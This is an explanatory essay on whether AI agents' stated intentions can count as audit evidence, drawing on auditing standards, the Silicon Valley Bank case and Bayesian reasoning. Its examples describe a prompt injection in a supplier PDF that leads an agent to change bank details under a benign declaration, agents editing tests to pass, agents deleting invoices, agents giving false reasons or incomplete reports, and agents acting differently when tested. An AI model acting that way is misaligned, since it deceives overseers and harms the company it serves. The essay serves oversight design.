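# Can an AI Agent's Stated Intentions Count as Trustworthy Audit Evidence?

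## What an agent declares and what counts as audit evidence

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, proposes an action such as running a command or sending an email, sees the result, and chooses the next action. The software around the model, called its harness, carries out the actions and usually writes the record of the run. Agents now work in ledgers, mailboxes and payment systems, and they often state in plain language what they are about to do and why. Such a statement is a declaration of intent. It takes an overseer almost no effort to collect, it arrives before the action, and it bears on the purpose of the action, which a log of actions leaves out.

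Financial auditors have a similar problem with people. A company's accounts can depend on what its managers intend, such as whether they plan to keep or sell an investment, and an auditor cannot inspect an intention. The profession therefore has rules for how much weight to give a manager's statement and what other evidence must accompany it. Auditors wrote those rules for people, and some fit agents better than others.

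### One sentence from an accounts agent

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department declares before it starts work, "I will reconcile March supplier invoices and email the exceptions to the controller." Reconciling an invoice means matching it against the order and the record of what arrived. Exceptions are invoices that don't match, and the controller is the manager in charge of the accounts. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a similar procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no human approval in between.

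An overseer who has only this sentence knows little more than that the model produced it. The sentence includes a subject, a month, two actions and one recipient, so the overseer knows to look afterwards for a set of matched invoices and an email, but not whether either will ever exist. The terms are also loose. "March invoices" could mean invoices dated in March or invoices that arrived in March, and an agent that ignores small differences will report fewer exceptions than one that ignores none. The sentence also doesn't include a reason or specify what else the agent might do while it has the ledger open.

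Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list three things an overseer needs to settle after an agent has acted: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. A declaration settles none of them, because the agent makes it before acting. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), to make a claim about an agent checkable, someone has to specify, before looking at any record, the policy that applies, the actions and period in question, the records that would decide the matter, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The accounts agent's sentence roughly specifies the actions and period but leaves out the rest, as does most of what companies write about their agents.

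An agent's stated intention is still useful. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that is asked to make some failing tests pass and runs a command that disables one line of the test file. A reviewer can't tell from the command alone whether the agent was exploring or switching off a test it could not satisfy. If the agent had to declare the command's purpose beforehand, the reviewer could compare that declaration with what the command did.

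### Four kinds of statement

Agents produce other statements about their work as well, and overseers tend to run them together. They differ in timing and in purpose.

| Statement | When | Who or what produces it | Purpose | In the accounts run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of intent | Before acting | The model, unprompted or because the harness requires it | To let someone approve, stop or later check the work | "I will reconcile March supplier invoices..." |
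| Reasoning trace | During the work | The model, as working text on the way to its next action | To reach an answer | "No order number on this one. Try matching on the amount." |
| Final report | When the work stops | The model, writing for the user | To give the outcome | "All invoices reconciled, nine exceptions sent." |
| Answer to questioning | Minutes or months later | The model, or a fresh copy of it, working from whatever text of the run survives | To account for what happened | "I left that invoice out because it was a duplicate." |

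The same model writes all four, and the harness at most prompts for them and stores them. So if the final report agrees with the declaration, the overseer still has evidence from only one source.

The answers an agent gives when questioned later are probably the easiest to overrate. A manager questioned in June can remember what happened in March, but a model usually has no memory of the run beyond the text it is given, so it interprets the record much as an outsider would. The reasoning trace is at least produced during the work, although its faithfulness (how far it reflects what drove the action) varies.

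None of these statements records what the agent did. Bobadilla and colleagues strictly separate the declaration, which is a claim by the model, from the effects of a command, which the harness observes. However, the harness still writes the record, which is a separate weakness.

### How a declaration can fail

A declaration can go wrong in four ways, and they call for different checks.

An agent may declare a task that was never its aim. For example, a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF could redirect the accounts agent to change that supplier's bank details, and the agent could hide this by declaring that it is reconciling invoices.

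The declaration may be true but leave out a second aim. For example, the agent might reconcile the invoices and email the exceptions, as declared, but also delete a few awkward invoices so that the list looks short. Bobadilla and colleagues found small cases of this in an experiment using coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests that an agent could pass only by cheating. In three runs, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described a problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." Such a remark can be true, but it doesn't mention the edit.

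The stated reason may not be the real one. Suppose the agent had added "because the month-end close is on Friday", when it was actually responding to a supplier's email asking for early payment. It could then do everything it declared, in the declared order, and the reason would be the only false part of its declaration.

Finally, the agent may have accurately declared what it intended to do and then done something else. For example, the ledger might lock when the agent is halfway through. The agent gets an error message and emails the exceptions it has found so far as if they were the full list.

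Only some of these are lies, if a lie is a statement that its maker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. Departing from a plan is not a lie, and an omission need not contain a false sentence. Even a false statement may be made without deceit. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes an example from an audit of Lita, a companion agent that the two had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita's stored account of itself included the theme that conversations were changing it, but two of its three layers of memory had never carried out the step meant to build up observations over time. This happened because the code compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The model had no way to detect this, because it was given entries from its memory but not the code that failed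 to merge them. Its builders had missed it too, although one of them had reviewed Lita's self-description against the memory store four months before the audit found the fault.

Records of the run do not clearly distinguish these failures. If no email reaches the controller, the agent may never have meant to send one or may have given up, and the missing email doesn't show which. A false reason leaves the same trail as a true one. A second aim shows up only if the overseer examines everything the agent did, including actions it never mentioned.

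"Intent" can simply mean the course of action a system is set on, or what it would go on to do if its tools worked and nobody stepped in. We can say that a chess program is set on winning a rook without deciding whether it wants anything. This definition leaves open whether an agent has a mind, and it is close to what we can establish about people. In a case that Zhao works through, the log proves that a click on "confirm" happened under an employee's account before an email went out, but even a complete set of records would not establish what the employee understood or intended.

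### What auditors mean by evidence

This section takes its terms from two auditing standards, ISA 500 and AS 1105. ISA 500 comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt. AS 1105 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. The current ISA 500 is available, with a few local changes, as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), which New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued in February.

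The IAASB (2026) published a draft revised standard on 5 August 2026 with a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. It is accepting comments until 15 December (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026) and aims for a final standard in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). Until then, the existing text applies.

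Both standards define audit evidence as the information an auditor uses in reaching the conclusions behind an opinion. This includes information that contradicts the company as well as information that supports it. In the XRB text, it can even include an absence, such as a manager's refusal to sign a statement the auditor has asked for. The accounts agent's sentence is therefore evidence. If the agent skips a declaration that the overseer required, that is evidence too. The auditor still has to judge how good the evidence is and whether there is enough of it.

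An *assertion* is a claim, stated or implied, that the auditor tests. PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts the assertions in a company's accounts into five groups:

- existence or occurrence: the assets are there and the recorded transactions took place;
- completeness: nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing;
- valuation or allocation: the amounts are right;
- rights and obligations: the assets and debts really are the company's;
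- presentation and disclosure: the accounts classify and describe everything properly.

Once the work is over, the agent's one sentence becomes several assertions: the matching took place, it covered every March invoice, and the email listed the right exceptions at the right amounts. It also implies that the agent did nothing else of consequence. Evidence for one of these assertions may be useless for another. For example, an email in the controller's inbox shows that a list was sent, but not that the list was complete.

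The direction of the test also matters. The XRB text illustrates this with money a company owes its suppliers. An auditor can start from the recorded debts to test whether they are real, but to find debts the company has left out, the auditor has to start from unpaid invoices, suppliers' own statements and later payments. An agent's undeclared second aim is like an omitted debt. Checking each promise in the declaration won't reveal it, so the overseer has to start from all the changes in the ledger and the mailbox and check whether the declaration covers each one.

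A *misstatement* is a difference between what someone reported and what they should have reported, whether by error or by fraud. The term is useful for agents because an overseer can establish that the final report is wrong by nine invoices without first deciding whether the agent lied, a question that may not have an answer.

*Sufficiency* is the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the quality is better, but under PCAOB standards they can't make up for poor quality by collecting more of the same evidence. For example, asking the agent five times whether it will email the controller produces little more evidence than asking once.

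*Appropriateness* is the quality of evidence, which consists of its relevance to the assertion and its reliability. The PCAOB staff guidance *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* notes that the more relevant information is sometimes not the most reliable, and that an auditor who relies on a weaker source needs additional evidence. An agent's declaration of intent is an extreme case, because hardly any evidence is more relevant to what the agent intends, but it comes from the least independent source possible, the agent itself.

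An audit therefore needs *corroboration*, which is support for a statement from a source that the person or agent making the statement does not control. A mail server's delivery log corroborates the agent's claim to have sent the email, provided the agent cannot write to the log. The agent's reasoning trace does not corroborate the claim, because the agent produces the trace itself.

Auditors call questioning people "enquiry", and both standards limit what it can prove. Under ISA 500, enquiry may reveal a misstatement, but enquiry alone ordinarily cannot show that there is none. An overseer can therefore act on the accounts agent's admission that it skipped some invoices, but would still have to check a denial. The XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011) similarly treats managers' signed statements as evidence that the auditor must have but that is never enough on its own.

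### Ranking the sources

ISA 500 and AS 1105 both give rules of thumb for which evidence is more reliable. Evidence from independent sources outside the company is more reliable than internal evidence, and effective company controls over how internal evidence is produced make it more reliable. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is better than evidence they obtain second-hand or by inference, and originals are better than copies. ISA 500 also ranks documents above oral statements, a rule AS 1105 does not list.

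The overseer can check the accounts agent's email by looking in the controller's mailbox or asking the team that runs the mail server for its log. The overseer can check the reconciliation by matching a sample of invoices again by hand, which auditors call reperformance. These checks give the strongest evidence, followed by the harness's log of the run and then the agent's own statement.

Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence from AI systems similarly, by asking who could have altered a record without anyone noticing. They grade evidence from 0 to 3. The agent's own narrative gets 0. Logs controlled by the agent's provider get 1, because they are protected only against tampering by the agent. Grade 2 requires an outside witness to hold a fingerprint of the record, so that later changes can be detected. Grade 3 requires the record to come from a computing environment that can prove what ran in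 it, which guards against fabrication from the start. They add that the grade does not measure how much a record covers. For example, a perfectly protected log of half the March invoices is evidence about only that half.

In the XRB text's example, notes from the time of a meeting are more reliable than what someone later says about it. This is because the notes were made at the time and nobody can quietly revise them afterwards. The same reasons apply to an agent, although a literal preference for documents over speech makes little sense when nearly everything an agent "says" is already text. A declaration that the overseer stored before the run is therefore better evidence of what the agent intended than an explanation the agent writes a week later.

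The XRB text states explicitly that the ranking has important exceptions. An independent source may not have the relevant knowledge. For example, the company that runs the mail server can confirm that a message went out, but not whether the attachment listed the right invoices. Outside documents may also reach the auditor through the company being audited. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from someone else, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out how the company received and handled it, and either to test whether the company changed it or to test the controls over it. The same caution applies if the accounts agent downloads the suppliers' statements and passes them to the overseer, because the agent could have changed them.

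Both standards warn that observing a procedure shows only how people perform it at that moment, and that they may perform it differently because someone is watching. The same concern applies to an agent that can tell a test run from a live one. An overseer who has watched an agent reconcile one batch correctly has good evidence about that batch, but not necessarily about others.

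## How auditors treat what managers say they intend

When a company's accounts depend on what its managers plan to do, the auditor asks them to confirm those plans in writing. ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, covers who should sign, what they must confirm, and what the auditor does if the confirmation conflicts with other evidence or managers don't provide it. Australia's version, the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2009), follows it almost word for word.

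### The representation letter

Towards the end of the audit, managers sign a letter to the auditor. In it, they must confirm that they have met their responsibility for preparing the accounts, given the auditor all relevant information, and recorded every transaction. The auditor can also ask them to confirm other things, such as plans that affect how items are valued or classified in the accounts. The letter must be dated as close as practicable to the date of the audit report, but not after it, because events up to that date can still change the accounts. If managers confirmed an intention halfway through the audit, the auditor may need them to confirm it again at the end.

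The people who sign the representation letter should be responsible for the accounts and know about the matters it covers. They may limit their statements to the best of their knowledge and belief, and the auditor may ask them to confirm that they asked colleagues about these matters first. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, advises that a representation has value as evidence only if the person making it is informed about the subject.

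Even when the letter is reliable, the auditor still has to collect the same evidence about each assertion as if the managers had signed nothing. The letter is required because documents alone can't settle some matters. An auditor can examine every contract the company hands over and still not know whether there are others, so the auditor has to ask the managers and get a definite answer. Likewise, if the value of an investment depends on whether managers intend to keep it, the auditor may be unable to gather enough evidence without their written statement. According to the XRB text, asking in writing also helps because managers often think harder about something they have to sign.

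An overseer who followed this rule would require a declaration from the accounts agent but still do every check the work would need without one.

### When the letter conflicts with the evidence, or never arrives

Suppose managers state in their letter to the auditor that they will keep a factory open, and the auditor then finds a draft contract to sell it. The auditor first has to try to resolve the conflict, and may find, for example, that the draft is three years old and the buyer went bankrupt. If the conflict remains, the auditor has to reconsider the managers' competence, integrity, ethical values and diligence, and then decide how far to trust everything else they have said or written, and the audit evidence in general. An unexplained contradiction about a factory can therefore lead the auditor to trust a statement about unpaid tax less. If the auditor concludes that the letter is unreliable,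 the audit opinion may have to change or, in the worst case, the auditor may withdraw from the audit.

Auditors consider managers' competence and diligence as well as their integrity, so they can stop relying on a manager who is careless but not dishonest. An overseer can likewise stop relying on an agent whose declarations of intent keep turning out wrong.

If managers won't give a statement that the auditor has requested, the auditor discusses it with them, reassesses their integrity, and considers the effect on the opinion. Under the AUASB text, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means reporting that no opinion is possible, if managers withhold the compulsory statements or if doubts about their integrity make those statements unreliable. The rule is this strict because without reliable statements the auditor doesn't know, for example, whether the company recorded all its transactions,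 and that doubt affects the whole of the accounts.

Managers can change the wording of the letter without refusing to provide it. In one of the XRB text's examples, they confirm that they have provided all the relevant information except for what a fire destroyed. The auditor can treat that letter as reliable and then consider how much the lost information matters. The accounts agent could similarly declare that it will reconcile all the March invoices except those from one supplier, whose files it can't open. That declaration is probably better evidence than an unqualified promise, and it shows the overseer which invoices to check.

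The American standard is AS 2805, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. It agrees with ISA 580 on the main point, that representations add to other audit procedures and can't replace them. In its example about intention, a company plans to close a line of business. If the auditor can't find enough other information to corroborate the plan, the auditor obtains a written representation as evidence of what managers intend. The standard's sample letter also connects such a plan to the minutes of a dated board meeting, which the auditor can check.

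The two standards differ somewhat on what happens when managers refuse to provide written representations. Under AS 2805, a refusal rules out a clean opinion and is ordinarily enough for the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw. However, the auditor may give a qualified opinion, which is a favourable opinion with a stated exception, depending on what managers withheld and why. ISA 580 requires a disclaimer if managers refuse to provide the compulsory statements and leaves the response to other refusals to the auditor's judgement.

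AS 2805 also says that if managers prevent the auditor from checking a material matter, the auditor must qualify or disclaim the opinion, even if the managers have signed a statement about it. Applied to the accounts agent, this rule means an overseer who can't get the mail server's log can't substitute the agent's assurance that it sent the email.

The same PCAOB booklet requires auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. This seems right for agents too, because an overseer who assumes that an agent is deceptive will learn as little from its declarations as one who believes all of them.

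### Four tests of a stated intention

To judge a company's stated intentions, ISA 580 suggests that the auditor consider one or more of the company's history of doing what it said it would do, its reasons for the choice, its ability to follow through, and any other information that is inconsistent with the stated intention. The standard gives each of these tests a single line and leaves the detail to the auditor's judgement. Suppose, for example, that a company owns a warehouse and its managers say they will sell it within a year.

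To test the company's **history**, the auditor would take old budgets, board minutes and representation letters, list the sales that managers said they were planning, and find out what happened to each. The auditor needs to start from these old statements because a list of completed sales would leave out the plans that failed and make the company's record look better than it is. If managers announced four sales in five years and completed one, their new statement is weak evidence, unless something outside their control explains the failures. A good record is also weaker evidence after the board changes, because it shows what the previous directors did.

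An overseer can build a record for an agent much faster. The accounts agent may do more runs in a month than a board makes property decisions in a decade, and each run produces a declaration to compare with what the agent then did. But the record describes one combination of model, instructions and tools. If the provider updates the model in April, the March record is evidence about a somewhat different agent.

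For the **reasons** test, the auditor asks the managers why they plan to sell the warehouse. If they answer that it is half empty, the auditor can check the stock records and ask the warehouse supervisor. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, since renumbered AS 2810, has a similar rule for unusual transactions. The auditor should corroborate managers' explanations and do further work if their answers are implausible, vague or inconsistent with other evidence. Knowing the reason also helps the auditor predict when a plan will change. If the company is selling the warehouse to repay a loan in June but refinances the loan in May, it no longer has that reason to sell.

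This test can confirm the facts that managers or agents cite, but not that those facts motivated their decisions. The warehouse may really be half empty while managers are selling it for another reason, such as to reach a profit target that determines their bonuses. Likewise, a calendar can confirm the date of the month-end close, but not that the close was the agent's reason for acting.

**Ability** is separate from sincerity, because managers who fully intend to sell the warehouse may still be unable to. The auditor would check that the company owns it outright, that its lenders allow the sale, that the managers have authority to approve it, and that the company could plausibly find a buyer at the price in the accounts. For the accounts agent, the overseer would check that it has a working login for the ledger, permission to email the controller, and a way to process all the March invoices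 without losing track of the early ones.

An overseer can also change what an agent is able to do, whereas an auditor can't stop a board from selling a building. If the overseer gives the accounts agent read-only access to suppliers' bank details, it matters much less whether the agent is sincere when it says it won't change them.

The last test is for **contrary information**, much of which turns up in evidence gathered for other purposes. A ten-year lease on the warehouse, signed in February, would be hard to reconcile with a plan to sell it empty, as would a large order for new shelving. The auditor might also read minutes of meetings held after the year end, look at later payments, or write directly to the property agent who is supposed to be marketing the building. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it could have found contrary information had there been any. For the accounts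 agent, contrary information would include a change to the ledger that the declaration doesn't cover, or an email to someone other than the controller.

The tests don't produce a score, and a company can do well on three of them and still fail because of the fourth.

### Accounting rules that tie intentions to conduct

Accounting rules give auditors some help. When the value of something depends on a plan, the rules often require more than the plan.

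Bonds are the best-known case. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with interest of 1.5% a year, and market rates then jump to 4%. A buyer could now get 4% elsewhere, so the bond would sell for only about $80. But if the bank keeps the bond for the full ten years, it will still get its $100 back. American accounting rules let the bank classify the bond as *held to maturity* and keep reporting it at roughly what it paid, if the bank has both the intent and the ability to hold it until it matures. If the bank might sell the bond earlier, it classifies the bond as *available for sale* and reports it at market value. Two banks with identical bonds can therefore report them at $100 and about $80 if their plans differ.

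A bank could abuse this by declaring that it will hold everything and then selling whatever it likes. The rules discourage this with a penalty that accountants call *tainting*. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a bank that sells part of its held-to-maturity portfolio generally has to reclassify the whole portfolio and show it at market value. If a bank held a thousand of the bonds in the example, selling one would put a loss of about $20,000 on its balance sheet instead of $20.

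The international standard on financial instruments, IFRS 9, instead classifies such assets partly by the company's business model for managing them. Paragraph B4.1.2B treats that model as a matter of fact and not merely an assertion. An outsider can usually observe it in what the company does, including how it reports the portfolio's performance to senior managers, how it manages the risks, and how it pays the people in charge. IFRS 9 has no tainting penalty. Unexpected sales don't force the company to reclassify the bonds it still has, but the company must consider those sales when it classifies new bonds.

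A hedge is a contract whose gains are meant to offset losses elsewhere, such as an airline's contract that pays out when fuel prices rise. Companies may use special accounting for hedges, and if a company could decide afterwards which contracts had been hedges, it could pick the ones that gave the best profit figure. IFRS 9 therefore requires a company using this accounting to document, at the start of the hedge, the contract, the item it protects, the risk, and how the company will judge whether the hedge works.

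Other rules require managers to have started acting on their intentions. Under IAS 37, the international standard on provisions, a company whose board has decided to restructure can record the cost only once it has a detailed formal plan and has either begun to carry it out or announced its main features to the people affected. To classify the warehouse as held for sale under IFRS 5, a company must have it ready for immediate sale, have started actively looking for a buyer, be marketing it at a reasonable price, and normally expect to complete the sale within a year.

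The hedge rule is probably the easiest to apply to agents, because an overseer can require a specific declaration before the run and keep a copy. Tainting works less well for agents, because withdrawing all of an agent's permissions after one departure from its declaration mostly hurts the company that wanted the work done.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a stated intent without the ability

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology and life-science start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve, and put a large part of the new deposits into long-dated mortgage bonds that the US government or its agencies had issued. It classified most of its bonds as held to maturity. In 2022 interest rates rose sharply. The balance sheet that SVB published in February 2023 included these figures:

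| At 31 December, $ million | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-to-maturity bonds, value in the accounts | 98,195 | 91,321 |
| The same bonds at market value | 97,227 | 76,169 |
| Difference | 968 | 15,152 |
| Total equity | 16,609 | 16,295 |
| Deposits | 189,203 | 173,109 |
| Short-term borrowing | 71 | 13,565 |

A company's equity is its assets minus its debts. At the end of 2022, the difference between the two values of the bonds equalled 93% of SVB's equity. If SVB had counted the bonds at market value, its equity would have been about $1.1 billion, ignoring tax. SVB disclosed the market value on the face of its balance sheet, but the bonds' classification kept the loss out of the totals. That classification depended on what SVB intended and was able to do.

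There was good evidence that SVB intended to hold the bonds to maturity. SVB attributed the $6.9 billion fall in its held-to-maturity portfolio in 2022 to $11.5 billion of repayments and maturing bonds, partly offset by $5.0 billion of purchases. The $9.5 billion of bonds it sold that year had been classified as available for sale. SVB also had a strong reason to keep the held-to-maturity bonds, because selling would have forced it to recognise the loss. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, said he had "no intention of using or selling" them, according to the Financial Times' *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (2023). Even when SVB urgently restructured its finances on 8 March 2023, the $21 billion of bonds it announced it had sold came from its available-for-sale portfolio.

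SVB's ability to hold the bonds to maturity was much more doubtful. About 94% of its held-to-maturity bonds, by value, had contractual maturities more than ten years away, although early mortgage repayments would have shortened that somewhat. SVB had funded them largely with deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice. Only $6.7 billion of its $173.1 billion in deposits was fixed-term, and about 94% of all deposits had no government guarantee if the bank failed. At the end of 2022, SVB had $39.9 billion in cash and available-for-sale bonds, of which $13.8 billion was cash and $26.1 billion was bonds.

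Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from SVB on 9 March. The Federal Reserve reports that SVB expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day and had too little cash and collateral to pay them. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

These figures show that SVB's ability to hold the bonds depended on its depositors, who had made no promise to stay. They don't prove that SVB was unable to hold the bonds on 31 December. A bank can borrow against bonds without selling them, and SVB might have managed if its depositors had stayed. But the accounts also contained warning signs. Deposits had fallen by $16.1 billion in a year, and short-term borrowing had risen from almost nothing to $13.6 billion.

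SVB's auditor, KPMG, signed a clean opinion on the bank's accounts and its controls over financial reporting on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank closed. American auditors must describe any *critical audit matters*, important matters that required especially difficult judgement. KPMG described one, the bank's estimate of future losses on loans, and did not list the bank's ability to hold its bonds.

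Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* covers a report in which Senate Democrats noted that the auditors had not considered the $15 billion fall in the bonds' value when they assessed whether SVB could stay in business. KPMG defended this by telling the committee's staff that the fall was temporary, would reverse over time, and did not affect cash flows. That is correct for a bank that keeps its bonds until they mature, but KPMG was assuming that SVB could do so, which was in doubt. The Democrats' report did not take a position on whether KPMG had met American auditing standards.

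Investors have sued over the same point. In June 2025, as CFO Dive reported, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss their case and accepted their argument that the held-to-maturity label signalled both ability and intent. The judge's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 5 August 2026) allowed them to add a fraud claim against KPMG. The investors allege that SVB had serious weaknesses in its controls, including those over its ability to hold the bonds. Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors in the case, counts about 300 new allegations drawn from KPMG's working papers and internal files in *SVB Investor's Securities Fraud Claims Against KPMG Given Green Light*. The ruling allows the claim to proceed but does not find that the allegations are true.

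It would have helped an auditor here to calculate how much SVB could pay out, and for how long, if a quarter of its deposits left. Asking Becker more questions about his sincerity would not have helped. The accounts agent's overseer could run a similar stress test by letting the agent's login expire halfway through the invoices.

### How far an agent resembles a manager

A manager's signature is valuable partly because the manager can be punished if the statement is false. In the United States, securities rules forbid a company's directors and officers to mislead its auditor, and those who do can face personal penalties. An agent can't pay a fine or go to prison. The company that runs it can be liable, so one solution is to have a responsible person sign for the agent's work. As a precedent, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), an older version of the standard from the United Kingdom's Financial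 Reporting Council, states that the most critical representations should come from the people who govern the company rather than its managers. But the person who signs for an agent needs to know what it did, because otherwise the signature is the uninformed kind that ICAEW warns about.

Managers can also refuse to sign, and auditors learn something from a refusal. A language model, however, will usually produce a statement in whatever form the overseer requests. If the accounts agent would confirm that its work was complete whether or not it was, its confirmation is not evidence that it was. A missing declaration may just mean that the software timed out. Before giving any weight to an unqualified statement, the overseer has to know how often the agent withholds or qualifies its statements when it should.

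Managers also have a reputation to protect. A finance director who deceives an auditor may never get another such job, and knows this when signing. An agent may keep no memory from one run to the next, and losing trust has no consequence for it unless its developer uses the failure in training. But one agent's failure has wider implications for the overseer than one manager's. If the accounts agent made a false declaration because of a flaw in its model, every other agent that uses the same model may have the flaw too, whereas one finance director's dishonesty is little evidence about the finance director of another company. Under ISA 580, auditors extend their doubt across one management team's statements. With an agent, they should extend it to other departments and other companies that use the same model.

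Managers and agents perhaps differ most in what they know. We normally assume that managers know their own plans, even if they conceal them, and they can ask colleagues about anything they are unsure of. An agent may write "I will reconcile March supplier invoices" before anything has settled what it will do later. It may also know little about its own workings, as with the companion agent Lita. ISA 580 requires new managers to sign written representations for the whole period under audit, including months before they arrived, but they can interview people who were there. A fresh copy of a model that signs for an earlier run has only the text that survives from it.

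An overseer can test an agent in ways that an auditor can't test a company. An auditor sees each year happen only once, but an overseer can restore the ledger and the mailbox to their earlier state and run the accounts agent a hundred times, or change one email and see whether the agent still does what it declared. An agent that departed from its declaration 3% of the time would get through 100 independent runs without a departure only about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). So if an overseer sees no departures in 100 runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 3%. The result doesn't cover conditions the overseer never tried, and it is less reassuring if the agent can recognise a test.

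An overseer of an AI agent can also record much more than an auditor can. Auditors work largely from samples, and most conversations between managers go unrecorded. A harness can store an agent's declaration, every command the agent then issues, and every reply it receives. Auditors rely on managers' statements partly because other evidence about a plan is limited. An overseer who has a complete record and can rerun the work has less need to rely on what the agent says about itself.

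## How much a declared intention tells, and how often agents keep to it

When the accounts agent declares that it will reconcile the March invoices, the overseer can consider the run safer only to the extent that agents that go on to do the task make such a declaration more often than agents that go on to do something else. If the two groups make it about equally often, the declaration provides almost no evidence, however sincere it sounds.

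### What a reassuring statement is worth

The rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence is Bayes's theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event isn't.

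Suppose, using invented figures, that the accounts agent departs from its task in 2% of runs, for example by changing a supplier's bank details. It makes a benign declaration, meaning one that mentions only the assigned work, before 99% of the runs in which it keeps to the task and 95% of the runs in which it departs. The prior odds of a departure are 2 to 98, and the likelihood ratio of a benign declaration is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1 to 51, or a 1.92% chance of departure, so the declaration lowers the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

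| What the overseer learns | Likelihood ratio for a departure | Chance of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 2% |
| The agent made a benign declaration | 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 | 1.92% |
| The agent failed to make one | 0.05/0.01 = 5 | 9.3% |
| The agent made one, and a later record check came back clean | 0.96 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048 | 0.1% |

Out of 10,000 runs, the agent departs from its task in 200 and begins 190 of those with a benign declaration. It also begins 9,702 of the 9,800 good runs with one. So 9,892 runs have a benign declaration, and 190 of them are bad. The remaining 108 runs have no benign declaration, and 10 of them are bad, which gives the 9.3%. That is nearly five times the starting risk, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation, because the agent did its job in the other 98 runs.

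The last row assumes a check of independent records that misses 5% of departures and never raises a false alarm, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05. The overseer would need about 73 benign declarations to get the same reassurance (0.96^73 ≈ 0.05). Those declarations would have to be independent of one another, but repeated statements by the same model are not.

The calculation also assumes that the check misses departures equally often whatever the agent declared. This may be too optimistic, because an agent that conceals a departure in its declaration may also be better at concealing it in the ledger. If the check missed 30% of those departures instead of 5%, a clean result would leave about a 0.6% chance of a departure, which is still far lower than with the declaration alone.

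### Assurances and admissions

The same arithmetic explains the auditors' rule that enquiry may reveal a misstatement but ordinarily can't show that there is none. Suppose the agent admits beforehand that it will do something outside its task in 10 of the 200 bad runs, and makes such an admission by mistake in only one of the 9,800 good runs. Of the 11 runs with an admission, 10 are bad, so an admission raises the chance of a departure from 2% to 91%.

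An agent's assurance that it will keep to its task is useful evidence only to the extent that agents planning to depart from the task would not give one. Most of them probably would, since an assurance is easy to give and is what an agent doing the ordinary task would write anyway. An agent's admission that it plans to depart from the task is stronger evidence, because most innocent agents have no reason to make one. Admissions lose this advantage if an overseer presses so hard that agents admit to things they never planned. An overseer who waits for admissions will also miss most bad runs, as in the example, where 190 of the 200 bad runs contain none.

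### When costless talk informs

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis on language models that break promises, summarizes Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 result on when a listener should believe such a message. Cheap talk can inform the listener when the two sides' preferences are close enough, but communication breaks down as those preferences diverge.

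A version of their model fits an overseer and an agent quite well. Suppose the agent knows how risky its planned work is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the overseer wants the amount of checking to match the risk. If the agent wants that too, it can state the true figure and the overseer can believe it.

Now suppose the agent prefers checking that is 10 points lighter than the overseer would choose. If the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would do better by understating every one, so the overseer can't trust them. A coarser message can still be credible. The agent calls the work "low risk" if the figure is below 70 and "high risk" if it is above, and the overseer checks at the middle of the range, 35 or 85. An agent whose risk is exactly 70 would like checking of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference between the labels. At any other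 risk, it prefers the accurate label. If the disagreement were 25 points or more, the agent would call everything "low risk", and the overseer would learn to ignore it.

A language model may not have preferences in this sense, but training can produce the same pattern. If developers reward a model whenever an overseer lets it proceed, it will probably learn to write declarations that overseers approve.

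The result also suggests that declarations are probably most useful for catching honest confusion and least useful in the runs that could do the most damage. An agent that has misread its instructions has no reason to hide the mistake. It may declare the wrong task, such as "I will reconcile May supplier invoices", and the overseer can quickly correct it. But if a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF has redirected the agent to change bank details, its aims conflict with the overseer's, and its declaration is likely to look normal.

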